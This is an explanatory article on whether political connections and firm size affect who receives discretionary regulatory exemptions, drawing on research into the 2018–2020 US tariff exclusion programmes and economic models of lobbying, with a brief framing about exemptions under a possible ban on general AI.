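# Political connections and who receives discretionary regulatory exemptions

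## What a discretionary exemption is and how favouritism is measured

A discretionary exemption is permission not to follow a general rule, which an official may grant or refuse after weighing the individual case. A trade office might exempt one imported product from a tariff, or an environmental agency might give one refinery another year to meet a pollution limit. If a law instead exempts every firm with fewer than fifty employees, the exemption is automatic, and a firm with forty does not need to persuade an official to grant it.

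Governments keep the power to grant exemptions because general rules fit some cases badly and emergencies can make compliance impossible. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) makes this defence in a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. It also warns that an agency that excuses some firms and not others may look biased, or be biased. Economists and political scientists have tested for one form of that bias by examining whether politically connected firms, or simply larger ones, win exemptions more often. In this research, a political connection is a measurable tie between a firm and officeholders, such as campaign contributions, lobbying or the hiring of former officials.

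Favouritism matters for a ban on general AI (systems able to do most kinds of mental work that people do) if officials may exempt a named developer or project. If exemptions went mostly to the largest or best-connected developers, the ban would stop their weaker rivals while the strongest companies continued to build general AI.

### Exclusions, waivers and sandboxes

For studying favouritism, it is more useful to sort exemptions by what the official excuses than by their official names. An exclusion frees a product from a tariff. A waiver frees a firm, plant or jurisdiction from a legal duty, usually for a limited time. A regulatory sandbox lets admitted firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and supervision. The Administrative Conference of the United States uses the terms differently: a "waiver" is when Congress expressly allowed an agency to excuse someone, and an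 "exemption" is when the permission is only implied.

Most of the statistical evidence comes from two American tariff programmes that began in 2018. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) decided Section 301 exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods, and the Department of Commerce decided Section 232 exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first programme in *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) and the second in *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020). The programmes differ in who may use an exclusion once an official has granted it, and this difference affects everything measured afterwards.

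| Type of exemption | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301 exclusion | USTR | 12 to 27 months, depending on the tariff list (GAO) | Any importer of the described product |
| Section 232 exclusion | Department of Commerce, until February 2025 | Generally one year, or until the importer has used up the approved quantity (GAO) | The firm that asked |
| Waiver | The agency that administers the rule | Usually a fixed period | The named firm, plant or jurisdiction, unless the agency extends it to a class |
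| Sandbox admission | The regulator that runs the programme | The test period | The admitted firm |

An exemption can be class-wide, meaning open to everyone in the same position, or firm-specific, meaning only the applicant may use it. A class-wide exemption is a poor way to favour one firm, because its competitors benefit too. But USTR usually wrote its exclusions as "carveouts", product descriptions narrower than the ten-digit customs code, and some could be narrow enough to fit only one importer's goods. Class-wide relief also makes it harder to count who benefited, because a company may benefit from a Section 301 exclusion even if it never applied or USTR refused its own request. Under Section 232, the firm that wins an exclusion is the one that benefits.

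Officials also vary in how much discretion they have. The Trade Act of 1974 does not require USTR to offer exclusions, and the choice appears to be USTR's alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301* (2021), a briefing for legislators. When USTR did offer them, it weighed several factors for each request, including whether the product was available outside China and how much economic harm the tariff would do. Its officials told GAO that no single factor was essential, so they might grant a request that showed severe harm even if the product was available elsewhere.

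### How studies measure connection and size

Researchers cannot observe influence directly, so they look for evidence of it in public records, most often records of campaign money. A US company sponsors a political action committee (PAC), which collects contributions from employees and other affiliates and passes them on to candidates; the company does not give to candidates itself. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched PACs to firms that had requested Section 301 exclusions and found one for about a third of them. Of the 2,114 requests from firms that contributed, 1,610 came from firms that gave to both parties, so they counted contributions to each party separately to show which one a firm favoured.

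Fotak and colleagues also divided each firm's contributions by its assets. Large firms give more, and officials might favour them for the jobs they provide, so an apparent effect of contributions could actually be an effect of size. Dividing by assets changes what "connected" means. If a firm with $100 million in assets gives $10,000 and a firm with $100 billion gives $1 million, the smaller firm gives $100 per million dollars of assets and the larger gives $10. The smaller firm therefore counts as ten times more connected, although a politician might well consider the larger donor more connected. The researchers report that their main results also hold without the division.

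PAC records miss other kinds of political connection. Executives donate in their own names, which Fotak and colleagues tried to measure by looking up each firm's five top executives in a database of individual donations. Trade associations lobby for members that have no PAC. Legislators may also help a firm without any recorded payment. Fotak and colleagues list press reports of legislators intervening for particular applicants, including a senator who backed an exemption for Honda's lawn-mower parts.

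Lobbying can also be measured, because US lobbyists must file disclosure reports. Fotak and colleagues used each firm's total lobbying spending around the 2016 election, on any subject. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, looked for lobbying on the tariffs themselves. They took reports on trade or tariffs from 2018 to 2020, searched the field in which lobbyists describe the specific issue, and had people read the results. Of 3,076 reports that mentioned China, only 1,724 concerned the Section 301 tariffs, so counting every mention of China would have included many unrelated reports. The method can misclassify firms that lobbied as firms that did not, because some lobbyists leave that field blank or nearly blank. Eldes and colleagues simulated such errors, including an extreme case in which only the unsuccessful applicants had hidden lobbying, and still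 found a positive effect.

Connections through former officials are harder to measure. Fotak and colleagues marked firms whose lobbyists had worked in the Trump administration or later joined it, which combines lobbyists who already had contacts there with those who gained them later. They also checked company directors' biographies for past federal employment. This measure is coarse because a director who once worked on farm subsidies counts the same as a former trade negotiator.

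Firm size is also hard to measure well. Assets and staff numbers come from company accounts, and detailed accounts are readily available only for firms listed on a stock exchange. Fotak and colleagues could therefore use only 7,015 of 52,747 requests. Their summary figures imply that the median request came from a firm with nearly $9 billion in assets, and that even a firm at the tenth percentile had about $410 million, so a "small" firm in that sample is not small in the ordinary sense. Eldes and colleagues kept private companies, which made most of the requests, by using Orbis, a commercial database that sorts firms into four classes from small to very large. This measure is less precise, since firms of quite different sizes share the top class. Assets and staff numbers are also poor measures of a firm's exposure to the rule, because a trading company with a dozen employees may import more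 than a factory with a thousand.

### Applying and being approved

The approval rate is the share of submitted requests that officials grant, so it does not measure differences between firms that apply and firms that do not. These differences, known as selection into applying, can give some firms an advantage before officials make any decision.

Suppose ten large firms file 20 requests each and 100 small firms file one each, and officials approve 15% of the requests from each group.

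| | Firms | Requests | Approvals at 15% | Approvals per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 200 | 30 | 3 |
| Small | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |

The officials have treated every request alike, but a large firm gets, on average, twenty times as many approvals as a small one. If we add 900 small firms that pay the tariff and never ask for relief, the approval rate stays at 15%, but small firms now hold 15 approvals among 1,000 companies, and the average large firm has 200 times as many approvals as the average small one.

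The right figure depends on whether the question is how officials behave, which approvals per request test, or who ends up with relief, which approvals per firm describe. Approvals per firm overstate the unfairness if the large firms import twenty times as many products, because those firms then have more to be excused from. Where the exemption is class-wide, some of the 900 firms that made no request may also be using exclusions that the large firms obtained.

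USTR required a separate request for each product, and officials told GAO that one company filed more than 10,000 of the roughly 53,000 requests. If every request counts equally, that company accounts for nearly a fifth of the data. Eldes and colleagues therefore also ran their analysis counting each firm once, and lobbying was still associated with success.

Lee and Osgood found that size, multinational operations and heavy imports from China all mattered for whether a firm applied in the Section 301 process. Eldes and colleagues built on that work to correct for selection. They estimated each firm's chance of applying and used it to calculate a correction term, which they added to their model of approvals. The term is largest for firms that applied despite a low estimated chance of doing so. If these firms share some hidden trait, such as unusually urgent need, the term should account for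 part of its effect. How much it accounts for depends on how well the model of applications predicts who applies, which is hard to check.

An agency can reject a request for filing errors before deciding whether to grant it. Firms filed 106,155 requests for Section 232 exclusions through the government's public comment website by November 2019, and GAO found that Commerce had rejected 19,261 of them, or 18%, in this way. Most of the errors were wrong customs codes. A firm could correct the form and file again, but Commerce treated this as a new request. An approval rate based only on the requests Commerce accepted for review would leave out these rejections, and firms without a customs specialist probably make such errors more often.

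### Reading a gap in approval rates

Published effects are easy to misread because they can be given in percentage points or as relative changes. A rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%. Fotak and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in contributions to Republicans, who held the White House at the time, goes with a 3.94-point higher chance of approval. (A standard deviation measures how widely firms differ; here it is about $6 per million dollars of assets.) Since 14.6% of requests in their sample succeeded, 3.94 points is a relative gain of about 27%. Eldes and colleagues write that lobbying raised the chance of success by "10% to 16%", meaning percentage points. On a base of 12.9%, that roughly doubles an ordinary request's chance of success, whereas a relative increase of 10% would raise it only to 14.2%.

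A large gap in approval rates between connected and unconnected firms does not by itself show favouritism, because connected firms may ask for different things. USTR split the tariffs into four lists and, by Eldes and colleagues' count, approved 33.8% of requests on the first but 4.9% on the third. A firm whose imports fell on the first list therefore had about seven times the success rate of one on the third, regardless of its political connections. To compare requests within the same list and industry, researchers use regression, which estimates how one factor relates to the outcome while holding others fixed.

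Controlling for merit can reverse a result. USTR had announced that it would be less willing to exempt products important to "Made in China 2025", Beijing's industrial plan. In the raw figures of Fotak and colleagues, such products make up 62.2% of approved requests and only 34.6% of rejected ones, the opposite of what that policy would suggest. But when requests are compared within the same list, product group and industry, those for these products have a much lower chance of approval, by an estimated 67.3 points. Fotak and colleagues explain the size of this gap by saying that requests for these products almost never succeeded, but their own raw figures imply that about 23% did, so the estimate deserves little weight.

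Differences in the quality of applications make favouritism harder to measure. USTR's classification experts recommended refusal when an applicant had not described its product in enough detail, including dimensions and materials, for them to draft an exclusion. A company that can afford lobbyists can probably also afford a good customs lawyer, and would then win more often even if the official knew nothing about its donations. The company's wealth would still give it an advantage, but a rule against political favours would not remove it.

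Causation can also run the other way, if firms start giving or lobbying because they need an exemption or expect to get one. Fotak and colleagues guard against this by using donations from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. They also checked that share prices of exposed firms fell when the government announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors had not expected them. Eldes and colleagues measured lobbying from 2018 to 2020, while the requests were under way. That ties the lobbying much more closely to the decision, but a firm may have hired lobbyists because its case looked winnable. Even a link between early donations and exemptions may not reflect favouritism, since companies that keep a PAC may also file more careful applications.

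Equal approval rates do not prove fairness. If connected firms expect favourable treatment, they may submit weaker applications, and an official who favours them could then approve connected and unconnected firms at the same rate.

Fotak and colleagues looked separately at cases where several companies sought exclusions under the same product code and got different answers, which removes much of the difference in merit between products. They also tested whether giving money to the opposing party lowers a firm's chances. Better paperwork should help a Democratic donor as much as a Republican one, so if donations to one party help and donations to the other hurt, the quality of the application is hard to accept as the explanation. Opposite effects also help show whether officials were returning favours (the quid pro quo channel) or had learned more from connected firms about the merits of their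 cases (the information channel).

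## Theories of why connected or larger firms might win more often

Economists have built formal models of both explanations. Each model shows which assumptions about officials the explanation depends on, and so what evidence would count for or against it.

### Exemptions in return for support

The standard model of policy in return for money is *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992; final version 1994). It deals with tariffs that protect whole industries, but the reasoning also applies to exemptions. Only some industries have lobbies, and each lobby offers the government a contribution schedule, which links the amount it will give to the policy the government chooses. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman 1995) restates the model and adds that these schedules are not contracts and lobbies seldom announce them. The government only has to understand that how much an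 industry gives depends on how it is treated.

The government then chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + a × W

where C is the total of all contributions, W is the welfare of the average voter, and a is the value the government puts on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Politicians want contributions mainly to pay for campaigns, and they care about welfare because prosperous voters are more likely to re-elect them. If a is 4, the government will accept a policy that costs the public $1 million only if it brings in more than $4 million. People outside the organised industries cannot bid, because politicians will not take the time to hear small offers, so they influence policy only as voters.

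An official who decided exemptions this way would approve a request whenever the contributions it brought in, plus *a* times its effect on the public, exceeded zero. A request that benefits the public would succeed without any contribution. If *a* is 4, a request that costs the public $10,000 would need a little over $40,000 in contributions, so a donor could win a case that a firm offering nothing would lose. Contributions therefore matter most for requests with little effect on the public, which may describe many exemptions for single products.

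Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on US trade barriers other than tariffs, using data from 1983. They write its prediction for the tariff t on an industry's competing imports as

t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (a + α) × z / e

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if not, α is the share of the population with a stake in some organised industry, z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. An organised industry gets more protection when its output is large, because its owners gain more from a higher price. If every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, I and α both equal 1 and the tariff falls to zero, because the lobbies cancel each other out. In this model, an industry gains from having a lobby only because other people do not have one.

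Goldberg and Maggi found that the pattern of US barriers broadly fitted these predictions, but that contributions had surprisingly little influence. They estimated a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so a, the ratio of the two, is about 49. At that value, a firm would have to contribute more than $49 million to obtain an exemption that cost the public $1 million. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. No one knows whether weights estimated from industry-wide barriers in 1983 apply to officials who decide on single products. Voters are much less likely to notice an exemption for one product than an industry-wide barrier, so officials may give less weight to its cost to the public.

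The model also does not fully fit the timing of the donations in the tariff studies. Its lobbies pay for a particular policy, but the donations that Fotak and colleagues measured came before the tariffs, so they cannot have been payments for particular exclusions. A quid pro quo could explain an effect of these donations only if it were part of a longer relationship, in which officials reward past supporters and expect their support to continue.

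### Exemptions in return for information

Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, models Section 301 exclusions on the assumption that lobbying helps firms by informing officials. In the model, the government first sets a tariff for each sector, knowing how much the sector's products differ from one another but not the facts about any particular product.

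Each firm then learns θ, the amount by which exempting its product would raise the government's objective. This political objective combines the profits of domestic producers, the profits of US firms that buy the inputs, tariff revenue and the earnings of Chinese suppliers, weighted by the government's priorities. If θ is high, a government that knew it would want to exempt the product, but the exemption would not necessarily benefit the public. The firm can pay a fixed cost c to lobby, in which case the government observes θ plus random noise. Otherwise, the government learns only that the firm did not lobby.

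Finally, the government forms its best estimate of θ from what it has observed. It adds η, a random political shock that stands for things such as which reviewer happens to get the file, and approves the request if

E(θ) + η ≥ 0

where E(θ) is the estimate. The political weights are the same whether or not a firm lobbies. Lobbying can change what officials believe about a product but not what they want, whereas in Grossman and Helpman's model the money itself is something the government wants.

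Only firms above a certain value of θ will lobby. The government cannot tell silent firms apart, so they all have the same chance of approval, P₀. For a firm that lobbies, the chance P₁(θ) rises with θ, because a stronger case tends to produce a stronger signal. Yan assumes that the firm's own benefit from an exemption, B(θ), also rises with θ, or at least does not fall. The firm's expected gain from lobbying is

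B(θ) × (P₁(θ) − P₀) − c

Whenever lobbying improves a firm's chances, the gain is larger for firms with a higher θ. So if lobbying is worthwhile for one firm, it is also worthwhile for every firm in the sector with a higher θ.

Suppose lobbying costs $20,000 and firms that don't lobby succeed 3% of the time. If an exemption would save a firm $100,000 and lobbying would raise its chance to 13%, lobbying would gain it $10,000 on average, so it stays silent. A firm with a stronger case (a higher θ) might save $400,000 and raise its chance to 33%. It would gain $120,000 on average, so it lobbies. Officials know that the firms with the best cases tend to lobby, so they count silence against a firm. A firm with a good case that could not afford the $20,000 would therefore look to them like a firm with a weak case.

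This result depends on firms most wanting the exemptions that the government would most like to grant. Yan says this is true under certain restrictions on how supply and demand respond to price, but leaves those restrictions to a later version of the paper. If it isn't true, firms with poor cases but a lot to gain might lobby too, and the decision to lobby would be weaker evidence of merit.

Yan chose parameters that made the model match the actual tariffs, the share of firms that lobbied and the approval rates of firms that did and did not lobby as closely as possible. The resulting noise is tiny, so the government learns θ almost exactly when a firm lobbies. The main obstacle to learning θ is the cost of lobbying, about $20,000 in a sector with $100 million of total spending. Yan then removed lobbying from the model. In two further versions, lobbying unexpectedly disappears or appears after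 the government has set the tariff, which separates lobbying's effect on the tariff from its effect on approvals.

| Version of Yan's model | Average added tariff | Approval rate | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 20.7% | 7.88% | $2.12 billion |
| No lobbying | 24.3% | 4.83% | $2.59 billion |
| Government expects lobbying, but it disappears | 20.7% | 5.31% | $2.17 billion |
| Government expects no lobbying, but it appears | 24.3% | 7.45% | $2.60 billion |

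Lobbying raises the approval rate from 4.8% to 7.9%, lowers the average tariff from 0.243 to 0.207, and reduces the welfare loss by about 18%, or about $470 million. Most of this gain comes from the lower tariff. If the government kept that tariff but lobbying disappeared, the loss would rise by only $50 million, so better choices about which products to exempt account for little of the gain.

Yan says the tariff is lower because a higher one would lead more firms to pay for lobbying, a cost the government takes into account. This explanation seems incomplete, because lobbying costs total only about $40 million in the model and the government's objective, as Yan sets it out, has no separate term for them.

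All these figures come from a model that assumes lobbying works by informing officials, so they do not test that assumption. Yan estimates the precision of firms' signals largely from the gap in approval rates between firms that lobbied and firms that did not. Officials who approved lobbying firms purely as a favour could have produced the same gap, and Yan's method would still attribute it to good information. When the model allowed several equilibrium cutoffs, Yan chose the lowest, at which the most firms lobby and the government learns the most.

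The model also fits one approval rate badly. In the average sector, firms that did not lobby won 9.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% in the model, so the model understates how well a firm could do without lobbying.

Yan gives reasons to think that information mattered. USTR's small staff had to judge tens of thousands of claims and relied heavily on what applicants told them. Approvals were also more common for products with signs of greater economic harm. Yan also points out that many firms lobbied and lost every request, but this is weaker evidence, because officials who traded exemptions for support would also turn down firms that offered too little.

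### How exemptions can make the rule stricter

The power to grant exemptions can change the general rule as well as who escapes it. Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li examined this possibility for the Section 301 tariffs, and Xie (2025) summarises their research for the Paris School of Economics in *Exclusions for Sale?*. Using customs records of the duties importers paid, Chor, Grant and Li estimated that exclusions covered $52.95 billion of imports, or 15.8% of those the government had targeted. The government gave up about $12.6 billion a year in potential revenue. Among product codes with at least one successful request, one cluster had almost none of its imports exempted and another had nearly all.

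In one model, a political change leads the US government to care less about the profits of Chinese producers, so it wants a higher tariff. But some US buyers depend heavily on Chinese goods, and taxing those goods does little to help US producers or to reduce Chinese profits. The government cannot identify these buyers from customs codes alone. An exclusion process gives them a reason to reveal their dependence. The government can then exempt the goods they need, which allows it to sustain a higher tariff on everything else.

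Chor, Grant and Li fitted the model to the data and estimated an average tariff of 21.5% with exclusions and 20.7% without them. The estimated welfare loss, compared with ordinary tariffs, was $14.4 billion with exclusions and $11.9 billion without. Xie attributes the difference to the higher initial tariff. On these estimates, the exclusions helped the importers who could use them but left the country as a whole worse off. They also made favouritism more harmful to everyone else, since a firm without an exclusion faced a higher tariff than it would have under a rule with no exceptions.

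Yan's finding that lobbying lowers the tariff need not contradict this, because the two papers make different comparisons. Yan compares an exclusion process with lobbying to one without it, while Chor, Grant and Li compare tariffs that allow exclusions to tariffs that do not. The papers' estimates of the actual policy's cost are harder to reconcile. Yan's is $2.12 billion, while Chor, Grant and Li's is $14.4 billion, nearly seven times as much, even though Yan borrows part of their framework. The models are therefore more useful for explaining how exclusions might work than for estimating their dollar cost.

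### Why larger firms have an advantage

Large firms can win more exemptions even if officials ignore size and donations. Preparing a request costs much the same whether a firm imports a little or a lot, but the saving from an exemption grows with the amount imported. If p is the chance of approval, t the tariff and M the firm's yearly imports of the product, a one-year exemption is worth p × t × M on average to a firm that applies. If applying costs f, it is worthwhile only when

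M > f / (p × t)

Suppose an application costs $5,000, the tariff is 25% and the chance of approval is 10%. A firm should apply only if it imports more than $200,000 of the product. If it can double its chance to 20% by spending another $20,000 on lobbying, it should do so only if it imports more than $800,000. Firms that import less than $200,000 never apply, and the largest importers succeed twice as often as firms that apply without lobbying, even though officials have no preference for large firms. If the agency became stricter and the basic chance of approval fell to 5%, the threshold for applying would double to $400,000, and the smallest applicants would be the first to stop applying.

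Companies that import many products can also spread the cost of lobbying across their requests. A $20,000 lobbying contract that supports forty requests costs $500 per request. Yan's model leaves out this advantage because it treats each product as a separate decision and gives every firm in a sector the same lobbying cost. Yan suggests that future work let this cost vary between firms.

The cost of applying does not, however, explain why large firms would have a higher approval rate. In the example, a firm with $100,000 of imports should apply only if its chance of success is above 20%, while the threshold for a firm with $1 million of imports is 2%. Small firms should therefore submit fewer but stronger requests. If large firms still win a greater share of their requests, they must have some other advantage, such as lobbying, better paperwork or favouritism.

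The incentive to apply also depends on who can use the exemption. If it is class-wide, a company that accounts for 80% of a product's imports gets most of the benefit, and a company with 2% may do better to wait for the larger one to apply. If it is firm-specific, a company gains nothing by waiting for another to apply, and the winner also gets a cost advantage over competitors that still have to follow the rule. Firms should therefore be willing to spend more on lawyers, lobbyists or politicians to win a firm-specific exemption.

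Under the quid pro quo channel, size helps more directly, because a large firm can afford to offer more.

### Telling the two channels apart

If connected firms win more often, either channel could be the reason, so researchers need to look for results that only one of them would predict. They can look for these in the reasons officials give for refusing requests. Chor, Grant and Li found that requests were more likely to succeed if a representative had filed them, if someone had written a supporting comment or if the firm had lobbied. Xie reports that when USTR refused such requests, it was less likely to say that the applicant had provided too little information. Chor, Grant and Li also found that lobbying on trade began to help only after the government announced the tariffs, and that lobbying on other subjects showed no such change.

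These results fit the information channel well, but they do not rule out favours. A firm seeking a favour would also lobby on the tariff itself, and only once the tariff existed. USTR took longer over these requests, possibly because reviewers had more evidence to read or because someone influential had asked them to look again.

Another test compares the merit of approved requests from donors and from other firms. If officials lower the standard for donors, the weakest requests they approve from donors should have less merit than the weakest they approve from other firms. There should be no such difference if donors win because they provide better information. This test requires a measure of merit that does not come from the officials or the applicants, and application records rarely contain one.

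Donations to the opposition offer the clearest way to distinguish the information channel from a quid pro quo. Under the information channel, a firm that donates to the opposition gains no access to the officials who decide, but it should do at least as well as a similar firm that gave nothing. If it does worse, officials appear to be reacting to whom it supported. Fotak and colleagues found that such firms did do worse in the Section 301 records, and concluded that exclusions were part of a quid pro quo.

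Grossman and Helpman's basic model does not predict this penalty, because it has a single government and no rival party. It would do so with one change. If officials also want to stop their opponents from raising money, their objective becomes

G = C − b × D + a × W

where D is the money that firms give to the opposition and b is how much officials mind it. Officials might also punish opposing donors out of partisan dislike, without expecting anything in return. That would be political favouritism, but not strictly a quid pro quo.

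The information channel could still explain why firms that give to the opposition win less often. These firms may import products with weaker cases for exemption, so it helps to compare firms that applied under the same product code. Officials may also distrust these firms and find the same evidence less persuasive when it comes from them. This is harder to rule out, but it would still mean that a firm's politics had affected its chances.

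## Application records from the 2018–2020 tariffs on Chinese goods

Companies and trade groups requested about 53,000 exclusions from the Section 301 tariffs between 2018 and 2020, and USTR refused 87% of them. USTR posted the requests and its decisions online, so researchers could match applicants to records of donations and lobbying. In its 2021 audit, GAO traced how USTR handled requests internally, which helps in judging how a political connection could have affected the outcome.

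### How USTR decided

For the first two tariff lists, five or six lawyers in USTR's Office of General Counsel read more than 14,000 requests. USTR received over 30,000 requests for the third list, so it hired contractors and borrowed staff from other agencies. The public had 14 days to comment on a request, and the applicant had seven days to reply. One reviewer then spent an average of 10 to 15 minutes on the request and recommended approval or refusal. A more experienced reviewer checked the recommendation in about the same time or less. If they favoured approval, customs specialists drafted the wording of the exclusion. The general counsel reviewed a summary of each case. For likely approvals, customs officials checked that they could apply the wording at the border, and other agencies could comment before the US Trade Representative made the final decision.

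Officials told GAO that the Trade Representative had always followed the general counsel's recommendation. One memorandum recommended 4,416 refusals. Yan notes that refused applicants had no formal way to appeal.

USTR had announced what it would consider:

- whether the product was available only from China;
- whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm to the applicant or other US interests;
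- whether the product was strategically important to Chinese industrial programmes such as "Made in China 2025";
- whether an exclusion would undermine the purpose of the tariffs;
- whether customs officers could tell the product apart from others.

No single criterion was decisive, and USTR never defined "severe economic harm". Its officials told GAO that they considered the size of the company's operations, how much it imported and whether it could absorb the tariff. According to USTR's training materials, harm was more likely if the product made up a significant share of the company's sales, but the materials set no threshold. A large company should therefore have found it harder to show severe harm from a tariff on one product. But reviewers tried to add up the effects across all of a company's requests, which helped firms that filed many.

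USTR gave a lack of severe harm, a loosely defined criterion, as the main reason for 69% of refusals. For another 23%, the main reason was that the product was available outside China. USTR never explained approvals in its letters.

GAO also examined the files of twelve exclusion requests from the third list. USTR was supposed to check that it had treated a company's requests consistently before the general counsel reviewed them. Eleven of the twelve requests required this check, but in two cases it came after the general counsel's review, and in two others the reviewer had not recorded the date. The general counsel's comment box was empty in every file, including one where the general counsel had reversed a recommendation to refuse. Twelve files are too few to show how common these lapses were, and GAO was auditing procedure rather than looking for favouritism. But the reversal shows that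 a senior official could approve a request despite a recommendation to refuse it, without recording a reason. GAO recommended that USTR document its procedures fully, and USTR agreed.

Success also depended heavily on the product. USTR approved 24% of requests for capital goods such as machinery, 7% for consumer goods and 2% for automotive goods. Its refusal rate rose from 66% on the first two lists to 95% on the last two, and most of that difference remained after GAO controlled for product type and other factors. Officials suggested that the later application forms, which asked for the company's revenue, had made it easier to see when a tariff would do little harm.

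The roughly 6,700 approvals produced about 2,200 exclusions, because several requests could lead to the same exclusion. Importers of an excluded product could claim refunds of duties they had paid since the tariff began. USTR later extended a quarter of the exclusions and let the rest expire.

### Donations to Republicans and Democrats

Fotak and colleagues studied 7,015 requests from listed firms, of which USTR approved 1,022 (14.6%). The approved requests came from firms that had given an average of $3.80 to Republicans and $0.31 to Democrats per million dollars of assets in the 2016 election cycle. For refused requests, the averages were $1.70 and $0.57. Having a PAC made little difference by itself. The paper's averages imply approval rates of 15.1% for requests from firms with a PAC and 14.2% for those from firms without one.

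To separate donations from other influences, Fotak and colleagues used a probit model, a form of regression for outcomes that can only be yes or no. Their main version estimates the chance of approval as

Φ(b + 0.0548 × R − 0.1613 × D + 0.0171 × L + controls)

R and D are a firm's contributions to Republicans and Democrats, and L is its total lobbying spending, all in dollars per million dollars of assets. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any score into a probability, and b is a constant. The controls include the firm's size and profitability, the tariff list, the industry, the product group and rough measures of USTR's criteria.

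An extra dollar changes the chance of approval very little for a request that is almost certain to fail, and more for one with an even chance. Fotak and colleagues therefore report average effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in giving to Republicans was associated with a 3.94-point higher chance of approval, and one in giving to Democrats with a 3.40-point lower chance. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying was associated with a 2.15-point higher chance.

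Each dollar given to Democrats lowered the score about three times as much as a dollar given to Republicans raised it. These coefficients imply that a company with a PAC that sent more than about a quarter of its money to Democrats would have scored higher by giving nothing. The average firm in the sample sent about a fifth, so its donations still raised its score overall.

Fotak and colleagues also looked at more personal ties. Firms' applications succeeded more often if they had hired lobbyists who had worked in the Trump administration or later joined it. Applications also succeeded more often when a firm's top executives had donated to Republicans, while executives' donations to Democrats had no clear effect. Having a director who had once worked for the federal government made no detectable difference. Neither did giving to President Trump's inauguration, although the paper gives no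 figures for that result. This fits poorly with the quid pro quo explanation, because an inauguration gift is a more direct favour to the president than a donation to a Republican legislator.

Contributions to powerful politicians should matter more if officials are rewarding support, so Fotak and colleagues repeated the analysis with contributions to senators only. The penalty for supporting Democrats and the reward for supporting Republicans were both larger per dollar than in the main model. For contributions to members of the Senate Finance Committee, which oversees trade, the penalty was significant but the reward was not. For contributions to Senate leaders, only the reward was significant. Fotak and colleagues write that every coefficient was larger than in the main model, but the estimated penalty for supporting Democratic leaders was much smaller and close to zero.

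### How many decisions politics changed

Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending raised the average chance of approval by 1.34 points, which comes to 94 extra approvals among 7,015 requests. Without it, they calculate, USTR would have approved about 930 requests instead of 1,024. (They use both 1,022 and 1,024 as the actual number.)

The 94 extra approvals are a net figure. Multiplying each average effect by the average amount spent gives about 93 approvals gained from donations to Republicans, 72 lost from donations to Democrats and 74 gained from lobbying. Donations therefore mostly affected which applicants won, adding only about 21 approvals to the total. The rest came from lobbying, which could have worked by informing officials.

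The calculation also omits a term that Fotak and colleagues included for having a PAC, which is negative and significant in the main version of their model. By their estimates, a firm with a PAC would have had to give Republicans about $8.50 per million dollars of assets, and Democrats nothing, just to match an otherwise identical firm without one. Nine in ten requests came from firms that gave Republicans less than $5.33 per million. The PAC term varies a lot between versions of the model, so it probably does not mean that having a PAC hurt. But with the term included, the calculation would no longer have shown a net gain from political activity. The penalty for supporting Democrats and the reward for supporting Republicans are better supported than the total of 94.

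### Testing the party effects

Fotak and colleagues ran many alternative versions of their model. In the table below, "1%" means that if the true effect were zero, an estimate that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred. The usual limit for calling a result significant is 5%, and 10% is weak evidence.

| Version of the model | Requests | Giving to Republicans | Giving to Democrats | Lobbying |
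|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 6,716 | Higher chance (1%) | Lower chance (1%) | Higher chance (1%) |
| Linear instead of probit | 6,716 | Higher (1%) | Lower (5%) | Not significant |
| Comparing firms within the same state | 6,716 | Higher (1%) | Lower (1%) | Not significant |
| Only firms that donated | 1,928 | Higher (1%) | Lower (1%) | Not significant |
| Spending not divided by assets (logarithms) | 6,716 | Higher (10%) | Lower (10%) | Higher (1%) |
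| Giving to Republicans left out | 6,716 | Not included | Not significant | Higher (1%) |
| Only codes with no competing requests | 1,754 | Higher (10%) | Lower (10%) | Not significant |
| Same code, different decisions | 1,836 | Higher (10%) | Lower (1%) | Higher (10%) |

The party effects have the expected direction in every row. They also hold without firms in solidly Republican states, which China had targeted with its own tariffs, without the industries that give most to Republicans, and after controlling for the number of people a firm employed. The effect of lobbying is less reliable, since it disappears in half of the versions shown.

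Dividing donations by a firm's assets matters more than the paper suggests. Without this step, the effects of donations to Republicans and to Democrats are both significant only at the 10% level, while the effect of lobbying remains strong. Dividing by assets gives more weight to donations from smaller firms, which are also more likely to suffer severe harm from a tariff on one product. Part of the apparent effect of giving to Republicans could therefore come from harm that the model does not measure. But that unmeasured harm would make donations to Democrats look helpful too, so it cannot explain why they are associated with a lower chance of exemption.

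The estimated penalty for supporting Democrats depends on comparing firms that gave similar amounts to Republicans. When Fotak and colleagues left donations to Republicans out of the model, the penalty shrank by more than half and was no longer significant. Including those donations is reasonable because most donors gave to both parties, so the benefit of supporting Republicans would otherwise hide the penalty for supporting Democrats. But it means that the evidence of punishment comes largely from firms that supported both parties in different proportions, and few donors in the sample supported only Democrats.

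The paper's best attempt to hold merit constant is its comparison of competing requests. Fotak and colleagues kept only cases where several firms requested exemptions under the same ten-digit product code and received different answers. In these cases, donations to Democrats reduced the chance of approval by more than twice as much per dollar as in the main analysis, while the benefit of donations to Republicans was smaller and less certain.

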